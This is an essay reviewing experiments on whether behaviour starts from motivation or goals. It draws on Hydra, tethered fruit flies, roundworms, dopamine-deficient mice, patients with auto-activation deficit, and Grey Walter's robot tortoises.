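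Giez also found that a network of neurons called N3, apparently the same as RP1, fired faster and more regularly after a meal and slowed down again over about 15 hours. When Giez destroyed the N3 neurons in fed animals, they opened their mouths after about 1.6 minutes in glutathione, compared with about 10 minutes for other fed animals. They also moved towards light, as hungry polyps do. In *Hydra*, as in the pond snail, hunger seems to work partly by reducing the inhibition of behaviour. But N3 does more than inhibit behaviour, because fed animals without it barely moved their bodies.

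It is still unclear how information about a meal reaches the whole nerve net. De La Cruz Rothenfusser, Yáñez-Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris*, used genetic data to map chemical signals that neurons could exchange without direct connections. These signals might carry the information, but the map is not evidence that they do.

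### Hunger changes how often Hydra jumps

Kim, Badhiwala and colleagues (2024), in *Phototaxis is a satiety-dependent behavioral sequence in Hydra vulgaris*, came close to separating initiation from steering in one species. They put polyps that had last eaten either 14 days or two days earlier in narrow lanes with a light at one end. The hungry polyps consistently reached the light within eight hours, while most of the fed ones wandered or stayed roughly in place.

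The team then analyzed the direction of the head, the length of each jump and the number of jumps separately. Hungry and fed animals pointed their heads in similar directions and made jumps of similar length, but hungry animals jumped more often. About half of the fed animals jumped three times or fewer.

A simulation supported this. In each small time step Δt, a simulated polyp jumps with probability λΔt, where λ is the number of jumps per hour in the real animals. This is a Poisson process, in which a jump is equally likely at every moment, like the end of a run in *E. coli*. The head's new direction is a weighted average of its previous direction and the direction of the light, with some noise. Changing only λ reproduced the difference between hungry and fed animals.

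When Kim and colleagues blocked the light but let its warmth through, the polyps still moved, but in no apparent direction. So light affects the animal's direction, and hunger affects how often it starts moving. This supports the idea that motivation helps start movement, but it doesn't show that hunger is necessary, because fed animals still jumped sometimes. Someone who thinks motivation must come first could say that the fed animals were still a little hungry, since they had gone two days without food.

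Kim and colleagues call the behaviour goal-directed, but in McFarland's terms their simulation is only goal-seeking. The simulated polyps reach the light because they have a bias towards it, without any representation of having arrived. Giez, in a statement from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, suggested that *Hydra* may go towards light in search of food. If so, the polyp benefits by finding food, which it does not have to represent either.

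### A fly in a white drum

The best-known experiment on spontaneous movement controlled the surroundings much more strictly. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued fruit flies to small copper hooks and hung each one from a meter inside a drum 58 millimetres across. The tethered fly beats its wings and tries to turn, and the meter records the twisting force 20 times a second. Flies in free flight go fairly straight and then turn suddenly, by up to 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second. When a tethered fly attempts one of these turns, the meter records a spike.

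Thirteen flies flew inside a blank, evenly lit white drum, where nothing they did changed what they saw. Another 13 could rotate a drum with a black stripe on it, and 13 more could rotate a drum with a uniform pattern of dashes. Each flight lasted 30 minutes, and the flies in the blank drum kept turning throughout.

To test whether the turns were mistakes caused by noise in a brain that only reacts to things, the team compared the times between turns with several kinds of random process. The flies had more long waits than a Poisson process would produce, in which the chance of waiting longer than a time t is e^(−λt), where λ is the average rate of turns. In the blank drum, the number of waits of length t fell roughly as t^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 3. If μ is 2, waits of ten seconds are 100 times rarer than waits of one second, compared with about 8,000 times rarer in a Poisson process that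 averages one turn a second.

A Poisson process can also produce many long waits if its rate drifts at random. To test whether this could explain the flies' behavior, the team shuffled the order of each fly's waits. The shuffled sequences rarely had the same correlation dimension, a measure of pattern, as the real one, whereas shuffling made no detectable difference for an artificial process with a drifting rate. The length of a fly's wait therefore depends partly on earlier waits. Chains of random processes, each driving the next, resembled the flies' behavior more closely if the links between them were nonlinear, but their long-range correlations were still weaker.

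Finally, the team fitted models to part of each record and used them to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models forecast better than linear ones, especially when the team used the raw turning force and not just the spike times. To check whether any nonlinear system would give this result, they built a virtual fly from three connected nonlinear units. When they tuned it to turn like a real fly, nonlinear models had no advantage. The advantage appeared only when they made the units unstable. They concluded that the fly's brain contains an unstable circuit, which they called an initiator, that produces turns by itself.

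This conclusion rests on statistics, since the team did not locate the circuit. Their virtual fly is also rather weak evidence, because it never showed the signature while turning like a fly. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) describes a different experiment that offers some support. When researchers silenced some neurons in the ellipsoid body, a structure deep in the fly's brain, the power law disappeared from the timing of the flies' walking, so a brain circuit must have been shaping that timing.

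### Neither random nor triggered

Here, a turn is random if earlier turns don't help predict when it will come, and triggered if a change in the surroundings sets it off. The turns in the blank drum seem to have been neither. They depended on the state of the fly's brain, which included traces of its recent actions, and small differences in that state could determine whether a turn came now or two seconds later. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* applied different measures to the same records and also found little randomness.

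A spontaneous turn still has causes. Someone who knew the exact state of the fly's brain might be able to predict the next turn, but a slight error about that state would soon make the predictions wrong, as happens with weather forecasts. This suggests an answer to C. D. Broad's objection about the timing of uncaused actions. An event inside the fly causes the turn, but that event may be a tiny fluctuation rather than the onset of a desire.

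### Action before reaction

Björn Brembs, who worked on the fly experiment, argues that spontaneous variation is an evolved trait. Predictable animals are easy to exploit. The tentacled snake startles a fish on one side, and the fish's escape reflex carries it into the snake's mouth. Birds called painted redstarts frighten flies into jumping and catch them in the air. A cockroach is harder to exploit because it runs from a puff of air at an angle that varies from one escape to the next. Fixed responses are often more efficient, so Brembs thinks animals need a balance between efficiency and unpredictability, and that their brains control how much their behavior varies.

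Flies on the torque meter can learn to vary their movements less. If a beam heats the fly whenever it turns left, it comes to make fewer left turns. Brembs points out that the fly cannot know at the start that its own turning controls the heat, and nothing in the drum indicates what to do. It has to try its movements and find out what they change. *All brains possess free will because there is no design in biology* (Brembs, 2013) summarises the argument by describing brains as "output-input systems" rather than input-output systems.

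This is a good argument against requiring every action to begin with a suitable belief, as Davidson's account does for intentional action. The fly can't believe that turning right will stop the heat until it has turned right. But the argument doesn't show that action comes before motivation, since the heat already gives the fly a reason to do something.

Brembs defines an action as behaviour for which nobody can find an eliciting stimulus, or whose timing or strength varies too much for the word "response" to be useful. Brembs counts an animal as the agent of its behaviour if nothing outside it is enough to cause that behaviour. Frankfurt's view is nearly the reverse, because it defines action by whether a movement is guided, regardless of its origin. Brembs's definition seems too broad, since it would count an epileptic seizure that begins in the brain as an action, although Brembs accepts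 that nobody is responsible for a seizure.

The pattern of turns is also not enough to support the evolutionary claim. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Methods Developed for Ocean Data Applied to Study of Fruit Flies*, Brembs took the nonlinear signature to indicate a brain function that evolved to generate variation. The psychologist David Gilden replied, in Science News' *Fly Moves*, that many physical systems between stability and chaos have a similar structure, including traffic, which did not evolve to be unpredictable. The examples of predators and prey are better evidence that variation is useful, though they mostly concern escape rather than movement from rest.

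Brembs presents this as a scientific version of free will. Randolf Menzel, who studies bees, told Science News that the results have nothing to do with free will, and Ball (2007), in *Do flies have free will?*, objects that free will is not a scientific concept. Even if they are right, the experiment can help answer the separate question of whether a fly starts its own turns.

### What else might be moving the fly

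A fly's internal state can change even when its surroundings don't. Maye and colleagues did not measure hunger, arousal or any other drive, and they assumed that the flies were highly motivated to escape. A fly struggling to get off a hook has a motive and perhaps a goal. The experiment therefore can't establish the steering-only claim, which requires activity that starts without motivation.

An urge to escape would explain why the flies kept turning for half an hour, but not why they turned when they did. Brembs's initiator might explain the timing, even if a drive keeps the flies turning. Testing whether the drive is necessary would require changing it while keeping the drum the same. Experiments on arousal and dopamine come closer to doing this.

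The fly in the drum was also already flying, because flies tend to start flying when their feet lose contact with the ground, and the hook kept its feet in the air. Only the turns were spontaneous, so one could describe them as changes in steering. *Hydra* is the better example of movement that begins from rest.

A fly's surroundings matter much more in ordinary flight. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (2013), Censi, Straw and colleagues found that a single feature of what free-flying flies saw could account for 93% of their turning decisions. Flies in the white drum turned without a trigger, but this doesn't show that flies usually do.

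A spontaneous movement can be useful without that use being the animal's goal, as with the plankton that move up and down each day. Maye and colleagues suggest that the flies' pattern of turns may be a built-in search strategy, because a power law with μ near 2 is an efficient way to search for scarce, scattered targets. *Hydra*'s spontaneous contractions may also be useful. Giez's thesis reports that they help carry chemicals to and from the body surface, where friendly bacteria live, and that the mix of bacteria changes when the polyp contracts less often. Natural selection could have favoured the contractions for this reason without anything in the polyp representing the bacteria.

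## Worms, flies and mice: what arousal and dopamine contribute to starting

Researchers have changed or removed internal states that seem to affect general activity in worms, mice and other flies, though nobody varied the motivation of the flies in the white drum. These experiments are the best available test in animals of the claim that action needs at least diffuse motivation.

### One drive for every need

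In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that hunger, thirst, pain and all other needs feed a single general drive. The drive energises whatever the animal does but gives it no direction. Direction comes from habits, which are learned links between a situation and a response. Hull multiplied the two:

E = H × D

Here E is the tendency to make a response, H is the strength of the habit and D is the drive. If D is zero then E is zero, however strong the habit, so the equation is a precise form of the claim that action requires diffuse motivation. The theory also implies that making a hungry rat thirsty should make it work harder for food, and some early experiments found effects of this kind. But thirsty rats eat less dry food, which is hard to explain if the two needs simply add up.

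The British ethologist Robert Hinde criticised a wider family of theories in "Energy Models of Motivation" (1960). In the best known, Konrad Lorenz's, drive builds up like water in a tank until some behaviour releases it. Hinde thought these theorists had started with a metaphor and ended up treating the energy as something the nervous system really stores. An animal often stops because of what it has just encountered, not because it has run out of anything. For example, a bird may stop building because the nest in front of it is finished.

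The neuroscientist Donald Pfaff later revived the general part of Hull's idea without the stored energy. He defined an animal with more generalised arousal as one that responds more to stimuli of every sense, moves more and reacts more emotionally. These traits should therefore be correlated, which can be tested. When Pfaff's group compared mice on many such measures, a common factor explained roughly a third of the variation. The rest was specific to particular situations, so general arousal seems to be real but is only part of what makes a mouse active.

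*Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* similarly divides motivation into a directional side, which moves an animal towards or away from something, and an activational side, seen in how vigorously and persistently the animal behaves. Diffuse motivation has only the activational side.

### Roaming and dwelling in a worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. On a lawn of the bacteria it eats, it alternates between two states, roaming and dwelling. A roaming worm crawls at about a tenth of a millimetre per second and seldom turns. A dwelling worm moves at less than half that speed and keeps reversing, so it stays in a small area. Each state usually lasts for minutes and then changes abruptly, often with no apparent trigger.

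In *Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States*, Flavell, Pokala and colleagues (2013) looked for the chemical signals that control the switch. They tested 57 mutant strains, each lacking either a receptor for a signal or part of a direct connection between neurons. Each worm spent 16 hours alone on a lawn marked into 86 squares, and the team counted the squares its tracks entered. Normal worms explored about 70% of the lawn. Worms without a serotonin receptor called MOD-1 explored more, while those without the receptor for PDF, a small protein that some neurons release, explored much less.

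To find out what had changed, the team filmed worms for 90 minutes, scored their speed and turning every ten seconds, and used a statistical model to infer which state each worm was in. In 350 normal worms, dwelling lasted 482 seconds on average. A worm was as likely to leave the state after one minute as after ten, just as a *Hydra* may jump at any moment. About 85% of roaming bouts belonged to a group averaging 75 seconds, and the rest averaged 520. The overall average was therefore 143 seconds, so a normal worm spends a little under a quarter of its time roaming.

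Worms that could not make serotonin, or lacked MOD-1, roamed for longer at a stretch and dwelt for less. Worms without PDF or its receptor roamed for less and dwelt for longer. *Molecular and Sensory Basis of a Food Related Two-State Behavior* (Ben Arous, Laffont and Chatenay, 2009) had reported that worms without serotonin dwell more, but Flavell and colleagues attributed this to a second mutation in the strain. Worms without PDF signalling were slower when they roamed, but they otherwise crawled almost normally and responded to touch, so they could still travel.

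The team also added light-sensitive proteins to particular neurons so that it could switch the signals on and off with light. One minute of light on the serotonin neurons made 70% of roaming worms start dwelling, compared with 19% of ordinary worms under the same light. Using light to imitate the effect of PDF made 77% of dwelling worms start roaming, compared with 11%. The new states lasted at least about as long as natural ones, so a brief signal can start several minutes of different behaviour.

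Natural switches between dwelling and roaming seem to begin inside the worm. Flavell and colleagues recorded NSM, one of the neurons that release serotonin, in 20 worms for a total of 384 minutes. With no visible trigger, NSM became active for about a minute at a time, and the worm slowed down. Its activity was already falling a minute or more before the worm set off on a forward run. According to *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, NSM is active for long periods during dwelling and silent during roaming, and NSM and the neurons that promote roaming appear to inhibit each other.

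Worms lacking both the serotonin receptor MOD-1 and the PDF receptor still switched between roaming and dwelling, but both states were short. So serotonin and PDF can each start a state and prolong it, but neither is necessary for it to begin. Flavell and colleagues do not know which neurons produce these short states.

### Is roaming simply arousal?

*Sensory neurons couple arousal and foraging decisions in Caenorhabditis elegans* calls roaming an aroused state, which is reasonable given how fast roaming worms move. But the chemistry doesn't fit a single scale from calm to excited. The review *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions through biogenic amine-mediated modulation* reports that serotonin from the NSM neurons promotes dwelling, while serotonin from another pair of neurons promotes roaming. In fruit flies, dopamine can raise or lower arousal depending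 on the circumstances. Flavell and colleagues therefore describe arousal as a state of a circuit rather than the level of one substance.

Hunger doesn't fit a single scale either, because it can make a worm move more in one place and less in another. Worms that feed poorly because of a mutation roam more. However, *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis* reports that worms that have gone without food dwell for longer once they find some, and that finding food after a long fast can make them stop moving altogether. A deprived worm benefits from staying on good food. Ben Arous and colleagues found that worms need to sense the nutritional value of their food internally in order to dwell, whereas signals from sensory neurons in the head prolong roaming. Hull's theory predicts that a hungry worm should do more of everything, but a general drive cannot explain both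 effects unless something in the worm also registers what is around it.

### Searching after the food has gone

A worm moved from its food to a bare plate turns and reverses often for about 15 minutes, which keeps it near where it started. Then it makes long forward runs with few turns, which carry it far away. Biologists call the first phase local search and the second global search.

The bare plate stays the same throughout, so the change must come from inside the worm. The worm doesn't know where other food is, and neither phase points it towards any. It only changes how often it turns. If a randomly moving animal's runs become four times as long at the same speed, its average squared distance from the start grows four times as fast, by the formula used earlier for *E. coli*. An internal state that fades with time since the last food is enough to widen the search from a few millimetres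 to the whole plate.

Like *E. coli*, the worm can find food this way without representing it. Dopamine also plays a part. In 2004 Thomas Hills, Penelope Brockie and Andres Maricq found that worms without their dopamine neurons did not search locally when they left food. The worms still crawled, but without the extra turning.

Worms are already moving both when they search locally and when they dwell. These experiments therefore show that an internal state can set how far an animal travels without specifying a destination. They don't test whether an animal needs such a state to start moving from rest, which would require studying an animal that stops.

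### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Neurons deep in the brain release dopamine widely, especially into the striatum, which helps to select and start movements. People with Parkinson's disease lose these neurons and find it hard to begin moving. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, removed dopamine more selectively than the disease does. They inactivated the gene for an enzyme that makes L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine. The body also needs this enzyme to make noradrenaline, so they then restored the gene in the cells that make noradrenaline.

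*Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (Palmiter, 2008) describes mice that lack dopamine. They seem normal at birth but become inactive and stop feeding within a few weeks, and without treatment they starve by four weeks of age. Their dopamine neurons remain, with nearly all the usual connections. A few minutes after an injection of L-DOPA, the mice move and eat more than ordinary mice, and with regular injections they grow almost normally. Each dose works for about ten hours, so researchers can study the same mouse with and without dopamine on the same day.

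A dopamine-deficient mouse starves if untreated, even though its body detects the shortage of food. *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004) describes mice that received either insulin or a sugar that cells cannot burn, both of which leave the body short of usable glucose. Ordinary mice respond by eating. The dopamine-deficient mice corrected their blood sugar in much the usual way but did not eat. Their need for food still set off reactions inside the body, but it no longer produced behaviour. Mice without dopamine still find sweet tastes rewarding, so food had not lost its appeal once they tasted it.

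Caffeine also makes these mice move and eat, without giving them any dopamine, which complicates the seemingly strong evidence above that an animal needs motivation to start. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) used caffeine to find out what else the mice lacked. They first gave ten mice L-DOPA and trained them to press levers for food. Then they put each mouse in a box with two levers, where only the lever under a blinking light delivered a pellet. For 12 days, five mice received L-DOPA before each session and five received caffeine.

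The mice on L-DOPA came to prefer the lever that delivered food. The mice on caffeine pressed the lever that did nothing about as often as the L-DOPA mice did, but they never preferred the food lever. When they earned a pellet, they usually wandered around the box a few times before going to the food tray, and they took longer to get there as the days went by. The L-DOPA mice reached the tray in less than five seconds. Both groups ate every pellet they earned.

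The caffeine restored activity without much of its direction. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if dopamine supplied only diffuse motivation, because then the mice's habits and appetites should have directed their behavior once anything else got them moving. The caffeine may not have bypassed the normal system entirely, since it acts on striatal neurons that also respond to dopamine and so could be affecting the same circuit in a different way. Robinson and colleagues point out that high doses of caffeine can also interfere with learning.

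### Activity that survives the loss

Other experiments raise the question of how inactive the mice really are. Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999), in *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*, found that the mice become active again about a day after an injection, when hardly any dopamine remains. Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017), in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, followed up by recording mice in their own cages, six to a group.

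Mice are active at night. A day after their last dose of L-DOPA, the dopamine-deficient mice had less than 2% of the normal dopamine in the striatum. They were nearly motionless until the lights went out at eight in the evening, then became about as active as ordinary mice. After three days, when their dopamine was too low to measure, they still became active at dark, though less so. They went to their food about as often as ordinary mice and spent about as long eating. In an unfamiliar place they were hyperactive. They groomed less and rarely stood on their hind legs.

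Fujita and colleagues can't say whether darkness or an internal clock prompted the mice to start moving. If it was darkness, the mice resemble animals that need a stimulus before they will move, but if it was a clock, they started by themselves without dopamine. Keeping them in constant darkness would help to distinguish these explanations.

The mice took in less food despite their many visits, so the team concluded that they were still motivated to eat and perhaps had trouble swallowing. The mice also struggle with hard pellets, which is why the team gave them a soft gel. Trouble with swallowing could explain some of the starvation in earlier work, but not why Robinson's mice, which ate small pellets well, were slow to go and get them.

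The mice may also have adapted because they had lacked dopamine since birth. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, left ordinary mice motionless for hours and stopped them from eating, but it had much less effect on the deficient mice. A brain that develops without dopamine can presumably start some movements another way. *Dopamine-Independent Locomotor Actions of Amphetamines in a Novel Acute Mouse Model* avoids this problem by using a drug to stop dopamine production suddenly in adult mice. L-DOPA restored their movement, and amphetamines also affected it independently of dopamine.

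### Flies do better without it

Riemensperger, Isabel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral consequences of dopamine deficiency in the Drosophila central nervous system*, bred fruit flies that cannot make dopamine in the nervous system. The adults had no detectable dopamine in the brain. They were less active than normal flies, slept longer and moved less well, but they lived about as long and still moved away from electric shocks.

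Flies that live a normal lifespan without dopamine must find food and eat it, so they can start acting without dopamine. It still affects how much they do, and probably how well they do it. But these flies have lost only one source of motivation, since flies also use PDF and octopamine, a relative of noradrenaline, to stay awake and active. The same problem applies to the mice and worms. If several chemicals support arousal, removing one can show that it contributes, but not that an animal could act with no motivation at all.

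### People who wait to be asked

A few people with small injuries to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain do almost nothing unless someone prompts them. The basal ganglia are a group of structures that includes the striatum. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes the condition as a failure of spontaneous mental activity that outside stimulation can completely reverse. Patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. The three patients in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) had normal intelligence and little or no trouble moving.

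*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes several patients. A young woman's parents left her on a bench in a village square one morning, and she was still there after sunset. A university professor who used to start work at three in the morning would sit silently in front of his neurologist until the neurologist asked the first question, which he answered well. When asked what he had been thinking about, he answered "nothing at all." He was not sad or bored, and he had not changed seven years later.

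These cases match the pattern that would best support the motivation-first claim, since activity no longer starts by itself but a stimulus still triggers it. A request prompts such a patient roughly as a typed message prompts a chat program. The match isn't perfect, because prompting sometimes fails and the patients do some things unprompted. Two of the three patients in the 1984 report had repetitive habits that looked like compulsions. Another of Laplane's patients had a habit of counting, and such a compulsion would be odd in a person with no internal source of action.

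Other patients show that having a goal is not enough to start an action. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with adynamia, who often talk about their plans and know what they want to do but lack the drive to begin and need help. This is consistent with the goal-first claim, which is only that a goal is necessary.

### Motivation, threshold or effort?

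An animal that stops acting may have stopped wanting things. But it may want them as much as ever and have a movement system that needs a stronger push, or it may find the effort too great. A simple rule helps to keep these apart. Suppose that an animal starts an action when

mV − kC > θ

where V is the value of the outcome, C is the effort the action costs, m and k are the weights the animal gives to each, and θ is the threshold for moving. Missing motivation means a low m, intolerance of effort means a high k, and a sluggish movement system means a high θ. Any of the three would make the animal act less often, so counting its movements can't tell them apart. They differ in which actions suffer. A low m removes the difference between good and poor outcomes. A high k does most damage to costly actions, while a high θ holds everything back equally.

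The dopamine-deficient mice on caffeine responded similarly to a lever that gave a reward and one that didn't, which suggests a low m. But they may simply not have learned which lever was which. When Robinson and colleagues gave them L-DOPA, they improved gradually, as if they were learning the task for the first time. An earlier experiment by the same group gives stronger evidence for a low m. Mice on caffeine chose at random between two arms of a maze, only one of which held food. On their first day with L-DOPA they mostly chose the arm with food, so they must have learned where it was while they lacked dopamine, but not acted on it.

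John Salamone ran the best-known experiments on effort. Rats with little dopamine in part of the striatum keep pressing a lever when one press earns a pellet, but many give up when each pellet takes dozens of presses. If ordinary food is lying in the cage, they eat that instead of working for tastier pellets. These rats still have an appetite and can still press a lever, so a high k is the natural explanation, although a rat that values the tasty pellets less would make the same choice.

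Robinson and colleagues ran a similar test on mice in which a virus had restored dopamine mainly to the dorsal (upper) part of the striatum. These mice pressed as much as normal mice, even when six pellets required 300 presses. So dopamine in that region is enough for both choosing and working. The test can't show which of these dopamine supports directly, because both recovered together.

Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, held motivation constant while testing the effect of dopamine loss on movement. They trained thirsty mice to push a weighted lever with the left forelimb, whenever they liked, for a drop of water. The mice stopped making large pushes if they had drunk beforehand, so they were working for the water. The team then destroyed the dopamine neurons on one side of the brain. Seven mice with damage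 on the left still pushed well. Eight with damage on the right, the side that mainly controls the left forelimb, pushed more slowly and less far, and earned fewer drops.

Both groups had lost about the same amount of dopamine. The mice drank as much as before, and the impaired ones tried the lever far more often than mice that weren't thirsty. A general loss of motivation would not weaken one limb and spare the other. The result fits either a higher threshold for moving the weakened limb or a greater weight on the effort of moving it, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

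Liu and colleagues also tested whether quick bursts of dopamine set the strength of each push. L-DOPA restored strong pushes by raising the background level of dopamine, without restoring the bursts. Briefly silencing or stimulating the dopamine neurons did not change the pushes under way. The measurements could detect a change, since the mice pushed harder when the team raised the distance required for a reward. A steady supply of dopamine seems to be enough, as one would expect of a diffuse state rather than a signal that controls each movement.

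*Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* reports that people do reach faster when a reward exceeds their expectations, and dopamine neurons are known to signal such surprises. Liu and colleagues suggest that dopamine bursts may work more slowly, by strengthening whichever movements they repeatedly accompany. Their experiment does not settle whether dopamine helps start an action. Raising dopamine levels does make animals act more often or sooner. A recent review, *Reduced striatal dopamine transmission as a transdiagnostic substrate of psychomotor retardation*, concludes that dopamine's main influence is on starting and carrying out deliberate actions, not on the details of the movement. Another recent review, *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales*, describes models in which patients move slowly because movement seems to take more effort, although they can still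 move fast.

Emergencies show that the ability to move often survives. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* notes that people with Parkinson's disease who can barely move may suddenly run from danger. In *Learning deficits in rats overexpressing the dopamine transporter*, rats whose brains clear dopamine unusually fast would not explore a new place or work through a maze for food, but they swam when researchers put them in water. These cases rule out paralysis, but they don't distinguish between the three explanations, because getting out of deep water is valuable enough to overcome a low m, a high k or a high θ.

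The clearest separation between reacting to a reward and working for it comes from people. *Disconnecting force from money* compared 13 patients who had auto-activation deficit with 13 who had unmedicated Parkinson's disease. In one task the patients squeezed a handgrip as hard as instructed, and in another they could win different sums of money by squeezing harder. Both groups followed the instructions equally well. Their skin also reacted equally to the sums on offer, which suggests that the money mattered to them. But only the patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for larger sums.

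The squeeze takes the same effort in both tasks, so neither weakness nor intolerance of effort explains the difference. The step from valuing the money to acting on it, m in the rule, had failed. The patients with Parkinson's disease had lost much of their dopamine but kept that step, so treating a loss of dopamine as a loss of motivation is risky. The task also began with a cue from the experimenter, so it tested how value affects the force of an action, and only indirectly why these patients start so few actions of their own.

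Someone who holds the motivation-first claim might accept that the problem in some of these animals is the threshold, because a threshold that varies while the ability to move stays the same would count as diffuse motivation. Pfaff's concept of arousal is similar, and *Should I stay or should I go* also treats arousal as an animal's readiness to react. On this reading, caffeine lowered the threshold in Robinson's mice without restoring the value of one lever over another.

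This defence makes the claim hard to test any further. A mouse whose threshold was too high for any stimulus to reach would look just like a mouse that could not move. Removing arousal completely wouldn't test the claim either, because an animal with no arousal is in a coma.

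## Tortoise robots and other machines that move without a goal

It is hard to be sure that an experiment on an animal has removed every source of motivation. A simple machine is easier to judge, because the people who built it know every part. Some of the best-known examples are the robot "tortoises" of William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol who studied the brain's electrical activity. Walter suspected that complex behaviour depends less on how many nerve cells an animal has than on how richly they are connected, and he wanted to see how much a machine with two "cells" could do.

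According to *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, Walter built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949. They were unreliable, and in 1951 his technician, Bunny Warren, built six better ones. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) includes Walter's notes from about 1960 for people demonstrating a tortoise, in which he contrasted it with a typewriter or a computer that "waits for a human being to operate it". Once switched on, the tortoise moved about without further instructions.

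### Two valves and a turning eye

The tortoise had three wheels. One motor drove the front wheel, and another turned the column that carried it, always in the same direction. A photocell at the top of the column pointed the same way as the front wheel, so it scanned the room as the column turned.

The "cells" were two valves, or vacuum tubes, which amplified the signal from the photocell. Each valve controlled a relay, an electrical switch that sent current to the drive motor when on and to the steering motor when off. The first relay could deliver only about half as much current as the second, because its supply ran through a headlamp and a resistor. Together, the relays produced four patterns of behaviour.

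| Situation | First relay | Second relay | Drive motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark: exploring | on | off | half speed | full speed |
| Moderate light: approaching | on | on | full speed | off |
| Bright light: retreating | off | on | full speed | half speed |
| Touching an obstacle | on, then off | off, then on | half, then full | full, then half |

In the dark, the first valve conducted strongly, which kept the second off. The wheel drove forward while the column turned, so the tortoise travelled in loops. Moderate light made the first valve conduct a little less. That was not enough to release its relay, but the second valve amplified the change and switched on its own relay. The column stopped turning, and the tortoise drove off at full speed in whatever direction the wheel was facing. Bright light reduced the current in the first valve enough to release its relay.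 The steering motor started again at half speed, and the tortoise veered away.

The tortoise approached a light clumsily. Its wheel usually stopped at a slight angle, so it curved off course until the photocell lost the light and the column began to turn again. Each correction left the tortoise pointing more directly at the lamp. Nothing in the circuit recorded where the lamp was, so the tortoise sought its goal without representing it.

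The shell hung from a rubber mount, and a knock closed a contact that fed the second valve's output back into the first. The two valves then switched the relays back and forth about once a second. The tortoise butted and turned, unaffected by light, until it was clear of the obstacle.

The drive motor ran in all four patterns because at least one relay was always on, and one was enough to power it. Light and obstacles therefore changed the tortoise's speed and direction, but it moved by default, like a bacterium whose motors turn whether or not food is nearby. This fits the steering-only claim well if the tortoise's movement counts as action.

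### Did the tortoise get hungry?

Walter gave the tortoise something like a need. As its battery ran down, he explained, the valves amplified less, so a bright light no longer made it retreat. He put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A freshly charged tortoise would turn away from the lamp, but a run-down one would drive into the hutch. The charger would then hold it still until the battery was full, after which the lamp would repel it again.

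The inverse-square law for light shows how this could work. The tortoise begins to retreat at a distance

d = √(gP/B)

where P is the brightness of the lamp, g is the amplification of the first valve and B is the signal that releases its relay. Suppose that a charged tortoise turns away 60 centimetres from the lamp, and that the charging contacts are 40 centimetres from it. If the amplification falls to a quarter, the distance halves to 30 centimetres, and the tortoise reaches the contacts.

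In a 1951 article quoted in *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), K. H. Fletcher suggested instead that a weak battery might not be able to run the steering motor, so the tortoise could not turn away. The battery's charge would count as motivation if, as Walter thought, it changed the tortoise's response to the same lamp while the tortoise could still turn, but not if the tortoise had merely lost an ability, like a bacterium that runs out of energy. On both accounts, a low battery stopped the tortoise from turning away, but the tortoise was already moving.

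The effect may never have occurred. Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked, and Walter admitted that most tortoises would run out of power before they reached the hutch. The lamp set the first hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to its replacement. Neither a restored tortoise nor modern replicas have shown the effect, although *Grey Walter's Tortoises* suggests that finer adjustment might produce it.

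The story that the tortoises returned to their hutch when their batteries ran low has survived, but the evidence for it has held up less well. *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, a museum-style caption, describes them dancing near the hutch before going in. A 1950 BBC newsreel shows Elsie going straight to the hutch, but Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled its steering for the shot.

### What Walter and his audience saw

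Walter described the tortoises in psychological terms from the start. In his 1950 *Scientific American* article *An Imitation of Life*, he reported that a tortoise in front of a mirror flickered and jigged at its reflection. Its headlamp went out whenever its photocell detected light, so the lamp's reflection turned the lamp off, and the darkness turned it back on. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* quotes him as saying that the same behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness".

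He also used the term "free will" for what a tortoise did when it was halfway between two equal lamps. It did not get stuck, because its turning photocell detected one lamp before the other. It drove towards one lamp, not necessarily the one the photocell had detected first, and later moved on to the other.

Photographs from Walter's house support some of these descriptions better than others. Each tortoise carried a candle, which left a trail of light on a long exposure. Two trails show Elsie finding her way into the hutch, so she could approach a lamp. But in the mirror photograph, the candle was far brighter than the headlamp, and Elsie seems only to have driven at the reflection and bumped into the glass. Holland also points out that circling a lamp is weak evidence of retreat from bright light, since a tortoise that kept losing the lamp and finding it again could leave a similar trail.

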